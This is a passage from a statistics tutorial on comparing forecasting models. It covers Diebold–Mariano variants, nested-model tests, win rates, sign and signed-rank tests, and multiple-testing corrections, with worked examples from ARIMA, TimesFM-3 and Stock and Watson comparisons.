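A test on eight differentials can be valid, but it seldom has much power. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, simulated tests at the 10% level with 8 to 64 forecasts. When two models were equally good at one-step forecasts, the corrected test rejected the null 8.5% to 10.3% of the time, close to the intended rate. With eight forecasts, its power reached 71% only when one model's mean squared error was 12 times the other's, whereas with 64 forecasts a ratio of 2 was enough for 70%. The simulated models' errors were independent, but real models' errors are usually positively correlated, which makes the differentials less variable and the test more powerful. Even so, eight quarters will rarely be enough to confirm a 10% gain on one product.

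At longer horizons, the estimated long-run variance can be negative because it is a sum of estimated autocovariances. The statistic then cannot be computed, since it requires the square root of that variance. If the two autocovariances in the 40-origin example had been −0.15 and −0.08, the estimate would be 0.36 − 0.46 = −0.10. In the simulations by Harvey and colleagues without autocorrelation, the estimate at horizon 6 was negative in 42% of samples with eight forecasts, 22% with 16, and under 2% with 64. It was also negative in about a third of samples that imitated a real study, with 21 forecasts of euro-area inflation three years ahead.

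Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero, which makes the statistic infinite, so the test rejects the null hypothesis. With eight forecasts at horizon 6, this rule rejected the null in 47% of samples in which the models were equally good, although the intended rate was 10%. Treating a negative estimate as a non-significant result lowered the rate to 5% but reduced the test's power. For horizons beyond one step, Harvey and colleagues recommend an estimator proposed by Coroneo and Iacone. It measures the strength of the slowest cycles in the differentials and averages their squares, so it cannot be negative. With this estimator, the test rejected the null in about 8% of the same samples.

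Autocorrelation can also extend beyond lag $h-1$. For instance, if ARIMA adapts slowly after a change in demand, the adaptive model may be more accurate for many months in a row, and the original formula would leave out most of that dependence. Adding more lags reduces this problem but makes the variance estimate noisier. Recent versions of the test, known as fixed-smoothing tests, use more lags and raise the critical value to allow for the noise.

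Shin and Schor (2026) give a real example, also with 40 forecasts, in *ForeComp*, an R package for such tests. They compare professional forecasters' estimates of current-quarter US output growth from 2007 to 2016 with a no-change forecast. Positive values favour the professionals. The critical values below follow from the formulas for each version.

| Version of the test | Statistic | 5% critical value | Significant? |
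|---|---|---|---|
| Original Diebold–Mariano | 2.79 | 1.96 | Yes |
| With the 1997 correction | 2.76 | 2.02 | Yes |
| A few lags with declining weights | 2.24 | 1.96 | Yes |
| Nine lags, fixed-smoothing critical value | 2.26 | 2.64 | No |
| Cosine-based variance estimate | 1.83 | 2.78 | No |
| Coroneo and Iacone's estimate | 1.98 | 2.45 | No |
| t-test on the means of five blocks of dates | 2.15 | 2.78 | No |

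The third and fourth statistics are almost the same, so their different verdicts come from the critical values. With this type of weighting, the critical value depends on $b$, the number of lags divided by the number of forecasts:

$$1.96 + 2.9694\,b + 0.4160\,b^2 - 0.5324\,b^3$$

For nine lags and 40 forecasts, $b$ is 0.225 and the result is 2.64. Shin and Schor recommend relying on the fixed-smoothing versions when the two kinds disagree. The professionals were probably still better, since over the 120 quarters from 1987 to 2016 the original statistic was 4.85 and Coroneo and Iacone's version was 5.21. The test on 40 forecasts had too little data to show this reliably.

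Shin and Schor used simulations to measure what the newer versions gain. They simulated two equally accurate forecasts whose loss differentials were autocorrelated well beyond lag $h-1$, and counted how often each test wrongly rejected equal accuracy at the 5% level. They also simulated forecasts that differed slightly in accuracy and measured each test's power, after adjusting all the tests to the same rate of false rejections.

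| Version | False rejections, 75 forecasts, horizon 3 | False rejections, 75 forecasts, horizon 12 | Power, 75 forecasts, horizon 3 | Power, 1,000 forecasts, horizon 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.1% | 16.0% | 7.8% | 71.0% |
| With the 1997 correction | 4.8% | 10.8% | 7.8% | 71.0% |
| A few lags with declining weights | 8.7% | 12.7% | 7.9% | 71.5% |
| More lags, fixed-smoothing | 4.5% | 5.2% | 9.7% | 75.4% |
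| Cosine-based | 4.1% | 4.5% | 9.2% | 75.6% |

At horizon 3, the 1997 correction is adequate. At horizon 12, it still gives about twice the intended rate of false findings, while the fixed-smoothing versions stay close to the intended 5% without losing power. With 75 forecasts, however, all versions detect a small difference only 8–10% of the time, barely more than the 5% expected if there were no difference.

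Adding more dates helps less when the outcome is very noisy. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) compares two sets of neural networks with a forecast that repeats the previous day's closing value of the S&P 500 index. Over 966 trading days, the networks had slightly larger errors, with test statistics of 1.35 and 1.15 in favour of the simple forecast. Neither difference is significant, and the study attributes this to low power instead of concluding that the methods are equally accurate.

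### Extreme errors

The normal approximation also fails when a few very large errors dominate the average. Suppose ARIMA forecasts 100 units, the adaptive model forecasts 110, and a bulk order takes sales to 600. The absolute errors are 500 and 490, a differential of 10. The squared errors are 250,000 and 240,100, a differential of 9,900. If sales had been 108, the squared differential would have been only 60. The absolute differential can never exceed the gap between the two forecasts, which limits the influence of one extreme outcome, but the squared differential has no such limit, so a single outcome can decide the comparison.

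In some data, extremes are so frequent that the variance is infinite, and the sample variance never settles down as more observations arrive. The tail index measures how frequent extremes are, and a value below 2 implies infinite variance. Squaring forecast errors halves the index. If the errors have an index of 3, their variance is finite, but their squares have an index of 1.5 and infinite variance. Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026) show in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* that the Diebold–Mariano statistic no longer approaches a normal distribution when the squared errors have infinite variance. In their simulations, a test at the 5% level rejected a true null hypothesis up to 70% of the time, and larger samples did not help.

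Their remedy is subsampling, which recalculates the statistic on many shorter stretches of the data and takes the critical values from the results. Subsampling changed the conclusion in a comparison of risk forecasts for emerging-market exchange rates. By the standard test, one model of changing volatility was significantly better than each of nine competitors. With the subsampled critical values, simple forecasts from a rolling window of past data were no longer significantly worse than any of the more sophisticated ones.

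The test can fail on quantile forecasts for the opposite reason, when no extreme outcome occurs during the test period. Suppose two models forecast the level that monthly demand should stay below 99% of the time, and one always gives 130 units and the other 140. In every month with demand below 130, the quantile loss is 1% of the unused stock, so the lower forecast's loss is smaller by exactly 0.1. If demand stays below 130 throughout the test period, every loss differential is 0.1, so the variance is zero and the test statistic is infinite. If 130 is in fact too low and demand has a 3% chance of exceeding it each month, there is still a 30% chance (0.97⁴⁰) that this never happens in 40 months, and the worse forecast would then appear significantly better.

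In *Comparing tail forecasts*, Coelho (2026) proves a general version of this result and concludes that the effective sample size is the number of outcomes beyond the forecasts. A test of 250 days at the 97.5% level contains about six such outcomes. In tests of that length on seven stock indices, 18.4% of the significant results favouring the less cautious model contradicted the ranking on the remaining days, compared with 6.9% of those favouring the more cautious model. A company that sets its stock by a high quantile should therefore count the months in which demand exceeded either forecast before it trusts the p-value.

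### When the adaptive model contains the benchmark

Some adaptive models nest their benchmark, meaning they include it as a special case. For example, an autoregression with drifting coefficients becomes one with fixed coefficients when the variance of the drift is zero. A pretrained network does not nest ARIMA in this sense, since nobody estimates its weights on the series in question.

If the smaller model is correct, the additional parameters of the larger one have true values of zero. The forecaster has to estimate them anyway, and the estimates will not be exactly zero, so they add noise to the forecasts. The larger model should then have the higher squared error in the test, even though the two models would be identical with unlimited data. Let $f_B$ and $f_A$ be the forecasts of the benchmark and the adaptive model, and let $e_B$ and $e_A$ be their errors. Since $e_A = e_B - (f_A -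 f_B)$, the differential in squared error is

$$e_B^2 - e_A^2 = 2e_B(f_A - f_B) - (f_A - f_B)^2$$

When the benchmark is correct, nothing known at the forecast origin can predict its error, so the first term on the right averages zero. The second is never positive, so it pulls the mean differential below zero. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, remove this handicap by adding the squared gap between the forecasts back:

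$$\delta^{CW} = e_B^2 - e_A^2 + (f_A - f_B)^2 = 2e_B(f_A - f_B)$$

The adjusted differential is positive on average if the adaptive model's forecast tends to fall on the same side of the benchmark forecast as the actual value. As before, the test statistic is the mean of the adjusted differential divided by its standard error. The test is one-sided because the only alternative hypothesis is that the additional terms help, so the 5% critical value is 1.645.

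Suppose the benchmark has a mean squared error of 25.0, the adaptive model has 25.6, and the squared gap between their forecasts averages 1.5. The mean differential is −0.6, and adding the 1.5 gives an adjusted mean of +0.9. If the standard error of the adjusted mean is 0.45, the statistic is 2.0. This is significant in favour of the adaptive model, although its forecasts were less accurate than the benchmark's.

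The result makes sense because the Clark–West test compares the two models at their true (population) parameter values. A significant result is evidence that the adaptive model's additional terms have predictive content, but it does not show that the model forecasts better with parameters estimated from the available data. In the example, estimating the parameters increases the forecast error by more than the additional terms reduce it. This could change once the company has a longer history and the estimates become more precise.

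Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, ask which forecasting procedure will do better, where a procedure includes the model, the estimation method and the length of the estimation window. Estimation noise then counts as part of a procedure's forecast error, so there is no reason to correct for it. In the example, any significant difference their test found would favour the benchmark. Their question is the relevant one for a company choosing what to run next year, while the Clark–West test is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether demand really follows drifting coefficients.

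The two approaches also handle the normal approximation differently. If the benchmark is correct and the estimation sample keeps growing, the two sets of forecasts converge. The differentials and their variance then both shrink towards zero, and their ratio may not be normally distributed. Giacomini and White avoid this by assuming a rolling window of fixed length, so that the estimates never become exact and the forecasts remain different. An expanding window, which many ARIMA comparisons use, does not satisfy this assumption. *Robust Tests for Factor-Augmented Regressions* (2025) instead calculates the two models' squared errors over test periods that only partly overlap, which keeps the variance of the difference positive.

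### Comparing forecasts and comparing models

Diebold returned to the test in 2015 to warn about how researchers used it. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, summarises his argument that tests of forecast accuracy are appropriate for evaluating forecasts but may be a poor way to examine a particular feature of a model, because they can have less power than a test on the full sample. A researcher who wants to know whether coefficients drift can test for drift directly on all the data instead of reserving 40 months to compare forecasts.

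Rossi replies that evaluating models on the full sample has its own risks. A flexible model can fit the past closely without forecasting well, and researchers who try many models will find one that fits by chance. Forecasting data outside the estimation sample reduces both problems, though an analyst can still search for a favourable test. Rossi also shows that drifting parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in forecast accuracy. Proving that coefficients drift therefore does not prove that a drifting-coefficient model forecasts better, which agrees with what Stock and Watson found in their 76 series.

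Sometimes only the forecasts are available. Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026), in *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*, point out that corrections for estimation noise require details of the model and its estimation, which most forecast providers keep private. The same problem arises with a commercial forecasting service. Diebold's warning matters little for the company with 20 products, because it wants to compare forecasts. The warning would apply if the company took a significant result as proof that its customers' behaviour changes in the way the adaptive model assumes.

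### A gain in only part of the test period

An average over the whole test period can hide changes in which model forecasts better. Richter and Smetanina (2020), in *Forecast Evaluation and Selection in Unstable Environments*, compare two models of the daily variance of IBM's share price, using up to 1,500 days of forecasts. They repeat the Diebold–Mariano test with different starting dates. For many dates the models do not differ significantly, but for some the first is significantly better, and for others the second is. An analyst could therefore report any of these three results by choosing the starting date.

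The fluctuation test, which Giacomini and Rossi introduced in 2010, examines the differentials in a window of $m$ dates that moves through the test period:

$$F_t = \frac{1}{\hat\omega\sqrt{m}}\sum_{j=t-m+1}^{t}\delta_j$$

Each $F_t$ resembles a Diebold–Mariano statistic for one window. The null hypothesis is that the models are equally accurate at every date, and the test rejects it if the largest $|F_t|$ exceeds a critical value. That value is higher than 1.96 because the test uses the largest statistic from many windows. At the 5% level, it is about 3.0 for windows that cover 30% of the test period.

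Suppose nearly all of the gain in the 40-origin example came from one year. The mean differential was 0.60 in those 12 months and 0.03 in the other 28, for an overall mean of 0.20. The statistic for that year is √12 × 0.60/√0.90 = 2.19. An analyst who had picked the year in advance, perhaps because a competitor entered the market then, could compare it with roughly 2 and call the gain significant. If the analyst found the year by looking through the results, the threshold is 3.0, which would require a mean differential of at least 0.82 in that window.

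A significant result can come from a constant gain as well as from a change in the lead, but the plot of $F_t$ over time shows when one model was ahead. The test can miss a brief advantage because a long window averages it away. Demetrescu and colleagues use much shorter windows with adjusted critical values, and their version remains valid in large samples even when the analyst doesn't know how the forecasters estimated their models. Applying it to the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, they find that the professionals beat autoregressions and no-change forecasts mainly in short recessions, and that the methods were comparable in calmer periods.

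Giacomini and White's framework includes a test of whether the current lead helps to predict the next one. For one-step forecasts, the analyst can estimate

$$\delta_t = \alpha + \beta\,\delta_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

and test whether $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both zero. If $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the expected differential is 0.50 after a month with a differential of 0.90, and −0.10 after a month with −0.30. The company could then use the adaptive model in the first case and ARIMA in the second. *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* objects that the null hypothesis behind this test, equal expected loss given everything known at the time, cannot hold when the models use rolling estimation windows. If so, a rejection alone is weak evidence, and the rule for switching models should prove itself on later data.

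Richter and Smetanina instead estimate the probability that a model will have the lower loss in the next period, with an interval around it. They choose a model only if the whole interval is above one half. The estimate is noisy because it depends heavily on the last few observations.

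## Counting wins and losses

Eight quarters of forecasts are seldom enough to tell whether the adaptive model beats ARIMA on one product. The company can use all 20 products by counting those on which the adaptive model had the lower error. The adaptive model won on 11 products and lost on 9.

The win rate is the share of series that the adaptive model wins, with a tie counting as half a win. In terms of the relative errors $r_i$,

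$$W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\mathbb{1}(r_i<1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}(r_i=1)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. For the 20 products, the win rate is 11/20 = 55%.

### The sign test

Suppose each model has an even chance of winning on any product, and the result on one product has no bearing on the others. The number of wins then behaves like the number of heads in 20 tosses of a fair coin. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely sequences of heads and tails, and 184,756 of them have exactly ten heads. All the others are at least as uneven as 11 to 9, so the p-value is

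$$p = 1 - \frac{184{,}756}{1{,}048{,}576} = 0.82$$

Two equally good models would produce a split of 11 to 9 or worse about four times out of five. More generally, if the model with more wins has $k$ of them out of $N$, the p-value is

$$p = 2\sum_{j=k}^{N}\binom{N}{j}\frac{1}{2^N}$$

With 20 products, 15 wins are significant at the 5% level (p = 0.041) and 14 are not (p = 0.12). For larger collections, the win rate must exceed about $0.5 + 0.98/\sqrt{N}$ to be significant, which is 60% for 100 series and 53% for 1,000.

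Real win rates are often close to these thresholds. Ebrahim and colleagues counted how many of their 1,000 M4 series TimesFM-3 did better on. TimesFM-3's mean error was 0.914.

| Opponent | Opponent's mean error | Series on which TimesFM-3 was better |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 1.280 | 80.1% |
| Theta | 0.970 | 56.8% |
| Exponential smoothing | 0.951 | 54.1% |
| ARIMA | 0.923 | 52.6% |
| Combination of the last three | 0.907 | 48.5% |

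The sign test gives a p-value of about 0.10 for TimesFM-3's 52.6% win rate against ARIMA. TimesFM-3 had a 4% lower mean error than exponential smoothing but lost to it on nearly half of the series. This is common when the relative errors vary a lot from series to series. If their logarithms follow a normal distribution with mean $-g$ and standard deviation $s$, the expected win rate is $\Phi(g/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. An average gain of about 4% ($g = 0.04$) with a standard deviation of 0.30 gives a win rate of only 55%.

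The sign test assumes nothing about the size of the wins and losses, but like the signed-rank test and the t-test described next, it assumes that the series are independent. If one warm autumn causes the adaptive model to win on ten series, those wins are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten, and all three tests will usually give p-values that are too low.

### The signed-rank test

The sign test gives the product with a relative error of 0.30 the same weight as one with 0.99. Wilcoxon's signed-rank test partly accounts for the size of each win or loss. We take the logarithm of each relative error, so that halving and doubling the error are equally far from zero. We then rank the 20 products by their distance from zero, from 1 for the smallest to 20 for the largest. Products with equal distances each get the average of their ranks.

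| | Relative errors | Ranks | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins | 0.99, 0.99, 0.98, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94, 0.90, 0.55, 0.42, 0.30 | 3.5, 3.5, 6.5, 6.5, 10, 12, 15, 17, 18, 19, 20 | 131 |
| Losses | 1.01, 1.01, 1.02, 1.03, 1.03, 1.04, 1.05, 1.06, 1.08 | 1.5, 1.5, 5, 8.5, 8.5, 11, 13, 14, 16 | 79 |

The null hypothesis is that the log relative errors have a symmetric distribution around zero. This would be the case if the two models were interchangeable, because swapping them reverses every sign. Each rank is then equally likely to belong to a win or a loss, so the sum for the wins has an expected value of $N(N+1)/4 = 105$ and a variance of

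$$\frac{N(N+1)(2N+1)}{24} = 717.5$$

The standard deviation is 26.8. The observed sum of 131 is (131 − 105)/26.8 = 0.97 standard deviations above its expected value, which gives a p-value of about 0.33.

To measure the gain, we use the Hodges–Lehmann estimate, which goes with this test. We average the log relative errors of each pair of products, including each product paired with itself, and take the median of the 210 averages. The median is −0.0147, which corresponds to a relative error of 0.985, or a gain of 1.5%.

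### The t-test on log relative errors

The paired t-test uses the full size of every log relative error. Their mean is −0.132, which is the logarithm of the geometric mean, 0.876. Their standard deviation is 0.344, so

$$t = \frac{-0.132}{0.344/\sqrt{20}} = -1.72$$

With 19 degrees of freedom, the p-value is about 0.10. The 95% confidence interval for the geometric mean runs from 0.75 to 1.03, so the data are compatible with anything from a 25% reduction in error to a 3% increase.

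The t-test requires the mean of the log relative errors to be approximately normal, which is doubtful with only twenty products and three extreme values. Extreme values shift the mean but also raise the standard deviation, so a better result on one product can make the evidence for the adaptive model look weaker. If the relative error on the first product were 0.03 instead of 0.30, the geometric mean would improve to 0.78, but the t statistic would shrink in size to −1.38 and the p-value would rise to 0.18.

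### Why the three tests differ

| Test | What counts on each product | Estimated gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign test | Who won | 1% (median) | 0.82 |
| Signed-rank test | Who won, and the rank of the margin | 1.5% (Hodges–Lehmann) | 0.33 |
| t-test on logs | The full margin | 12% (geometric mean) | 0.10 |

The three products with relative errors of 0.30, 0.42 and 0.55 account for most of the disagreement between the tests. In the sign test, they are three of the 11 wins. In the signed-rank test, they have the top three ranks, but the best product's rank of 20 is only a quarter higher than the worst loss's rank of 16. The t-test uses the log relative errors themselves, and the best product's is 16 times as large in magnitude as the worst loss's.

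The tests also differ in how much data they need. With normally distributed log relative errors and many series, a sign test on 100 series has about the same power as a t-test on 64, and a signed-rank test on 100 has about the same power as a t-test on 95. When extreme values are common, both can be more powerful than the t-test. An analyst who runs all three and reports the lowest p-value has more than the stated 5% chance of a false finding, so it is better to choose one test in advance. The company's protocol concerns the average gain, and if the company measures that by the geometric mean, the matching test is the t-test on logs. None of the three results is significant at the protocol's 5% level.

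### Intermittent demand

Ebrahim and colleagues had planned to use the signed-rank test on differences in scaled error, and they repeated all 180 comparisons between TimesFM-3 and the classical methods with a paired t-test. The two tests agreed in 163 comparisons and disagreed in 17. The largest group of disagreements came from the simulated intermittent demand, where TimesFM-3 was compared with the seasonal naive forecast, which here repeats the last observed value.

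The same forecasts could support a win for TimesFM-3, a win for the naive forecast, or no difference, depending on the test. TimesFM-3 came out ahead on the t-test at all four series lengths, but the signed-rank test showed no significant difference at any of them (p = 0.11 to 0.92). TimesFM-3 had a lower average error because of a minority of the series, and it was slightly worse on the other 64.5% to 72%. With 200 series at each length, a sign test would have shown the naive forecast to be significantly better every time (p < 0.0001).

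Suppose a model is slightly worse on seven series and much better on three. The signed-rank test ranks the differences by size, so the losses get ranks 1 to 7, which add up to 28, and the wins get ranks 8 to 10, which add up to 27. The sums are nearly equal, so the test finds no significant difference. If every win is larger than every loss, the sums balance in large samples when losses make up about 71% of the series, which is close to the share in the simulation. With a smaller share of losses, the test would have favoured TimesFM-3.

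Two methods can perform differently on such data even when the signed-rank test is not significant. The test's null hypothesis is that the log relative errors or error differences are symmetric around zero. Here they are strongly skewed, so the null hypothesis is false even when the test statistic is close to its expected value. For a shop whose costs depend on its total error in units, the mean difference is the relevant measure if absolute error is the right loss, which is doubtful for intermittent demand.

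### Adaptive and fixed models on 76 economic series

Stock and Watson's 1994 results show how much a win count also depends on which models are compared. They ran 16 models. Eight were the models already described, which used only a series' own past: one with fixed parameters, one recursive, two with rolling windows and four with drifting parameters. The other eight were counterparts that added six lags of a second series as a predictor. They paired each of the 76 series with each of the other 75 as the second series, which made 5,700 pairs. For each pair, all 16 models made up to 180 one-month-ahead forecasts, starting in January 1979, and the model with the lowest mean squared error won.

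Stock and Watson also ran the comparison on a smaller set of pairs. For each series, they kept the ten predictors that did best before 1979 according to an information criterion. The shares below add up to slightly more than 100% because they come from rounded figures.

| Type of model | Entrants | Share won, all 5,700 pairs | Share won, ten best predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed parameters | 2 | 30% | 27% |
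| Recursive | 2 | 27% | 26% |
| Rolling window | 4 | 18% | 18% |
| Drifting parameters | 8 | 27% | 31% |

Fourteen of the 16 entrants were adaptive, so a winner drawn at random would have been adaptive 87.5% of the time. With the ten best predictors, adaptive models won only 73% of the contests, though Stock and Watson present this as strong evidence that adaptive models outperform fixed-parameter ones. The two fixed-parameter models won the other 27%, more than twice their 12.5% share of the entrants.

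Dividing the wins by the number of entrants does not solve the problem. The four drifting-parameter models in each group differ only in the speed of the drift, so they often produce similar forecasts and split first places among themselves. The fixed-parameter model does not lose wins this way because it has no near-copies.

The definition of "adaptive" matters just as much. In the 73% figure, recursive re-estimation counts as adaptive. Elsewhere in the same paper, Stock and Watson group the recursive models with the fixed ones as traditional methods, and report that these won 57% of all 5,700 pairs. Adaptive models won about 70% of those pairs under the first definition and about 43% under the second. If the benchmark is an ARIMA model that the analyst re-estimates at every forecast origin, the second figure is the relevant one, because the benchmark itself uses recursive estimation.

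Comparing two models directly avoids the problem of unequal numbers. The table covers the eight models that used only a series' own past. Its last two columns show each model's mean squared error divided by the recursive model's, so a value above 1 means the recursive model had the smaller error.

| Model | Beats fixed model | Beats recursive model | Median error ratio | Lowest and highest ratio |
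|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed parameters | – | 36% | 1.003 | 0.959–1.158 |
| Recursive | 64% | – | 1 | 1 |
| Rolling, 240 months | 45% | 20% | 1.004 | 0.977–1.076 |
| Rolling, 120 months | 34% | 12% | 1.017 | 0.967–1.076 |
| Drifting, ratio 0.005 | 55% | 37% | 1.002 | 0.988–1.035 |
| Drifting, ratio 0.010 | 47% | 18% | 1.007 | 0.976–1.107 |
| Drifting, ratio 0.020 | 21% | 11% | 1.024 | 0.969–1.269 |
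| Drifting, ratio 0.030 | 13% | 7% | 1.040 | 0.973–1.413 |

The recursive model beat the fixed one in 64% of cases, but the fixed model had the lowest error of all 16 slightly more often, in 17% of the pairs against 15%. The recursive model was often close to the best without being the best, which a count of first places doesn't measure. Being close to the best that often is valuable to a company that wants one method for all its series.

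The 64% also rests on far fewer than 5,700 separate contests. Neither model uses the second series in a pair, so the result for industrial production, for example, is the same whichever of the other 75 series it is paired with. That leaves 76 contests, and the recursive model won about 49 of them. A sign test on these gives a p-value of about 0.016, whereas treating the 5,700 pairs as separate contests would put the result about 22 standard deviations from an even split. Even 76 overstates the number of independent contests, because the series include several closely related interest rates and measures of output.

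The wins were also small. The fixed model's median error ratio was 1.003, so recursive re-estimation lowered the mean squared error by about 0.3% on a typical series. It helped more on the worst series, but a win rate gives those no extra weight. Among the models with a second predictor, the fixed one won 13% of the pairs and the recursive one 12%. But at worst, the fixed model's mean squared error was 2.28 times that of the recursive model without a second predictor, while the recursive model's was 1.26 times. When the two were compared directly, the recursive model won 74% of the pairs.

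A test for instability was a poor guide to which pairs of series needed a highly adaptive model. At the 10% level, the test found unstable relationships in more than 70% of the pairs. When Stock and Watson limited the comparison to pairs in which it had already detected instability before 1979, the fixed models' share of wins fell only from 30% to 23%, and fast-drifting models still seldom won.

The abstract of the 1994 working paper ends with the finding that adaptive models, especially those with drifting parameters, had limited success in exploiting the instability. In the abstract of the 1996 journal version, Stock and Watson leave out that sentence and conclude that both the stability tests and the forecast comparisons suggest substantial instability in a significant fraction of the models. This change may affect how people remember the study, though it does not show that the forecasting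 results changed. Rossi (2021), for example, cites the 1996 version as evidence that instability is widespread. The most important finding for a comparison with ARIMA, that faster adaptation usually made the forecasts worse, is easier to find in the working paper.

### Ties and near-ties

Exact ties occur when two models make the same forecasts, for instance when both predict zero for a product that rarely sells. A benchmark's rules can also create ties. Shchur and colleagues give a pretrained model Chronos-Bolt's score on any task whose dataset overlaps with the model's training data at the same frequency. Moirai-2.0 therefore ties with Chronos-Bolt on at least 28 of the 100 tasks. These ties add 14 percentage points to each model's win rate against the other, regardless of how either would have scored on those tasks.

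The usual sign test drops ties, so its p-value should always appear next to the win rate. Suppose two models tie on 90 of 100 series, and one wins nine of the other ten. The sign test uses only those ten and gives a p-value of 0.02. The win rate, counting each tie as half a win, is (9 + 45)/100 = 54%, which makes it clearer that the choice of model rarely matters.

Near-ties cause more trouble, because the win rate counts them as full wins or losses. Ten of the 20 products have relative errors between 0.97 and 1.03, within the company's 3% margin of practical interest. If the two products at 0.99 had come out at 1.01, ARIMA would lead by 11 to 9, while the geometric mean would move only from 0.876 to 0.878. One remedy is to treat differences within the margin as ties, which gives the adaptive model six wins, four losses and ten ties. Its win rate is still 55% if each tie counts as half a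 win, but the counts now show that its lead comes from the ten products outside the margin. The analyst has to set the margin beforehand, because a different one could change the balance.

### Win rates with more than two models

Benchmarks with many models usually report an average win rate, the chance that a model beats a randomly chosen competitor on a randomly chosen task. As Shchur and colleagues note, it orders the models in the same way as their average rank. With $M$ models,

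$$\bar W_j = \frac{M - \text{average rank of model } j}{M-1}$$

A model's average win rate depends on which other models are in the comparison. Suppose the company adds the seasonal naive forecast, and the adaptive model beats it on 14 of the 20 products while ARIMA beats it on 18. The adaptive model's average win rate is then (55% + 70%)/2 = 62.5%, and ARIMA's is (45% + 90%)/2 = 67.5%. ARIMA moves into first place, although its forecasts haven't changed and it still loses to the adaptive model on 11 products.

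First-place counts are even more sensitive to new entrants. In the simulations by Ebrahim and colleagues, TimesFM-3 had the lowest mean error in 16 of 36 settings against five classical methods, and ARIMA had the lowest in ten. With nine more methods in the comparison, including an older TimesFM model and a second configuration of TimesFM-3, ARIMA was best in eight settings and the original TimesFM-3 configuration in fewer than seven. Even the original count of 16 was uncertain, with a 95% interval of 13 to 20 when the researchers resampled the simulated series, and they base no conclusion on it.

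Ranking models by average win rate can also give a different order from ranking them by average reduction in error. For probabilistic forecasts, Shchur and colleagues report an average win rate of 45.5% for an ensemble of simple statistical methods and 34.4% for CatBoost, a machine-learning method based on decision trees. But CatBoost has the higher skill score, which measures average error reduction relative to the seasonal naive forecast, at 23.0% against 20.7% for the ensemble.

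The win rate between two models does not change when other models are added to the comparison, so it is the better figure for choosing between ARIMA and one adaptive model. Shchur and colleagues compute confidence intervals for these pairwise win rates by bootstrapping. They draw a new set of tasks at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, recalculate the win rate, and do this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. For the 20 products, where the win rate is 55%, this method gives an interval of 35% to 75%.

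## What a non-significant difference means

The 55% win rate for the 20 products counts a relative error of 0.99 as a full win, although eight quarters of data are too few to distinguish it from 1.01. Many analysts therefore test each series separately and count only the significant differences, which sorts the series into significant wins for the adaptive model, significant losses, and undecided series. In the house price forecasts for 362 US metropolitan areas, for example, the pooled model had about 60 significant wins and very few significant losses, which left about 300 areas undecided.

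### False findings in the tally

Suppose two models are equally good on each of 200 series, and an analyst tests every series at the 5% level. On average, 200 × 0.05 = 10 tests will be significant by chance, five in favour of each model. If the tests are independent, the probability of getting no significant results is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,000. An analyst who listed only the adaptive model's wins would typically name about five series, all of them false findings. With 362 areas, chance would produce about nine significant wins for each model. The pooled model's 60 wins are far more than that, but the tests do not show which of them are real.

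Corrections for multiple testing limit one of two error rates. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false finding among all the tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false findings among the significant results. If $R$ results are significant and $V$ of them are false,

$$\text{family-wise error rate} = P(V \ge 1), \qquad \text{false discovery rate} = E\!\left[\frac{V}{R}\right]$$

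where $V/R$ counts as zero if nothing is significant.

The simplest way to limit the family-wise rate is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, a p-value must be at most 0.005 to count as significant. Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, showed how to find more real differences while keeping the same limit on the family-wise rate. We sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compare the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on. We stop at the first p-value above its threshold and treat it and all larger ones as non-significant.

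Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, use the same sorted list but look for the largest rank $k$ at which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where $q$ is the chosen false discovery rate. The $k$ smallest p-values are then significant. Here are both procedures at 5% for ten series:

| Rank | p-value | Holm's threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
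| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.026 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.028 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.041 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Seven series show a significant difference without a correction, two with Bonferroni, three with Holm's procedure, and six with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Holm's procedure stops at the fourth p-value, 0.012, because it is above its threshold of 0.0071. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure includes the fifth p-value, even though it is slightly above its own threshold, because the sixth is below its threshold.

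Corrections for multiple comparisons can change what a study concludes. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) compares a decision-tree program with three tuned versions of it on 14 datasets. The p-values were 0.016, 0.019 and 0.607. Only one improvement is significant at Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0167, but two are significant under Holm's procedure, which compares the second p-value with 0.025. Benjamini and Hochberg reanalysed 15 comparisons of outcomes from a trial of two treatments in 421 heart attack patients. The reduction in deaths had the fourth-smallest p-value, 0.0095, which is above Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0033 but below the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold of 0.0133.

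### Corrections when the series are related

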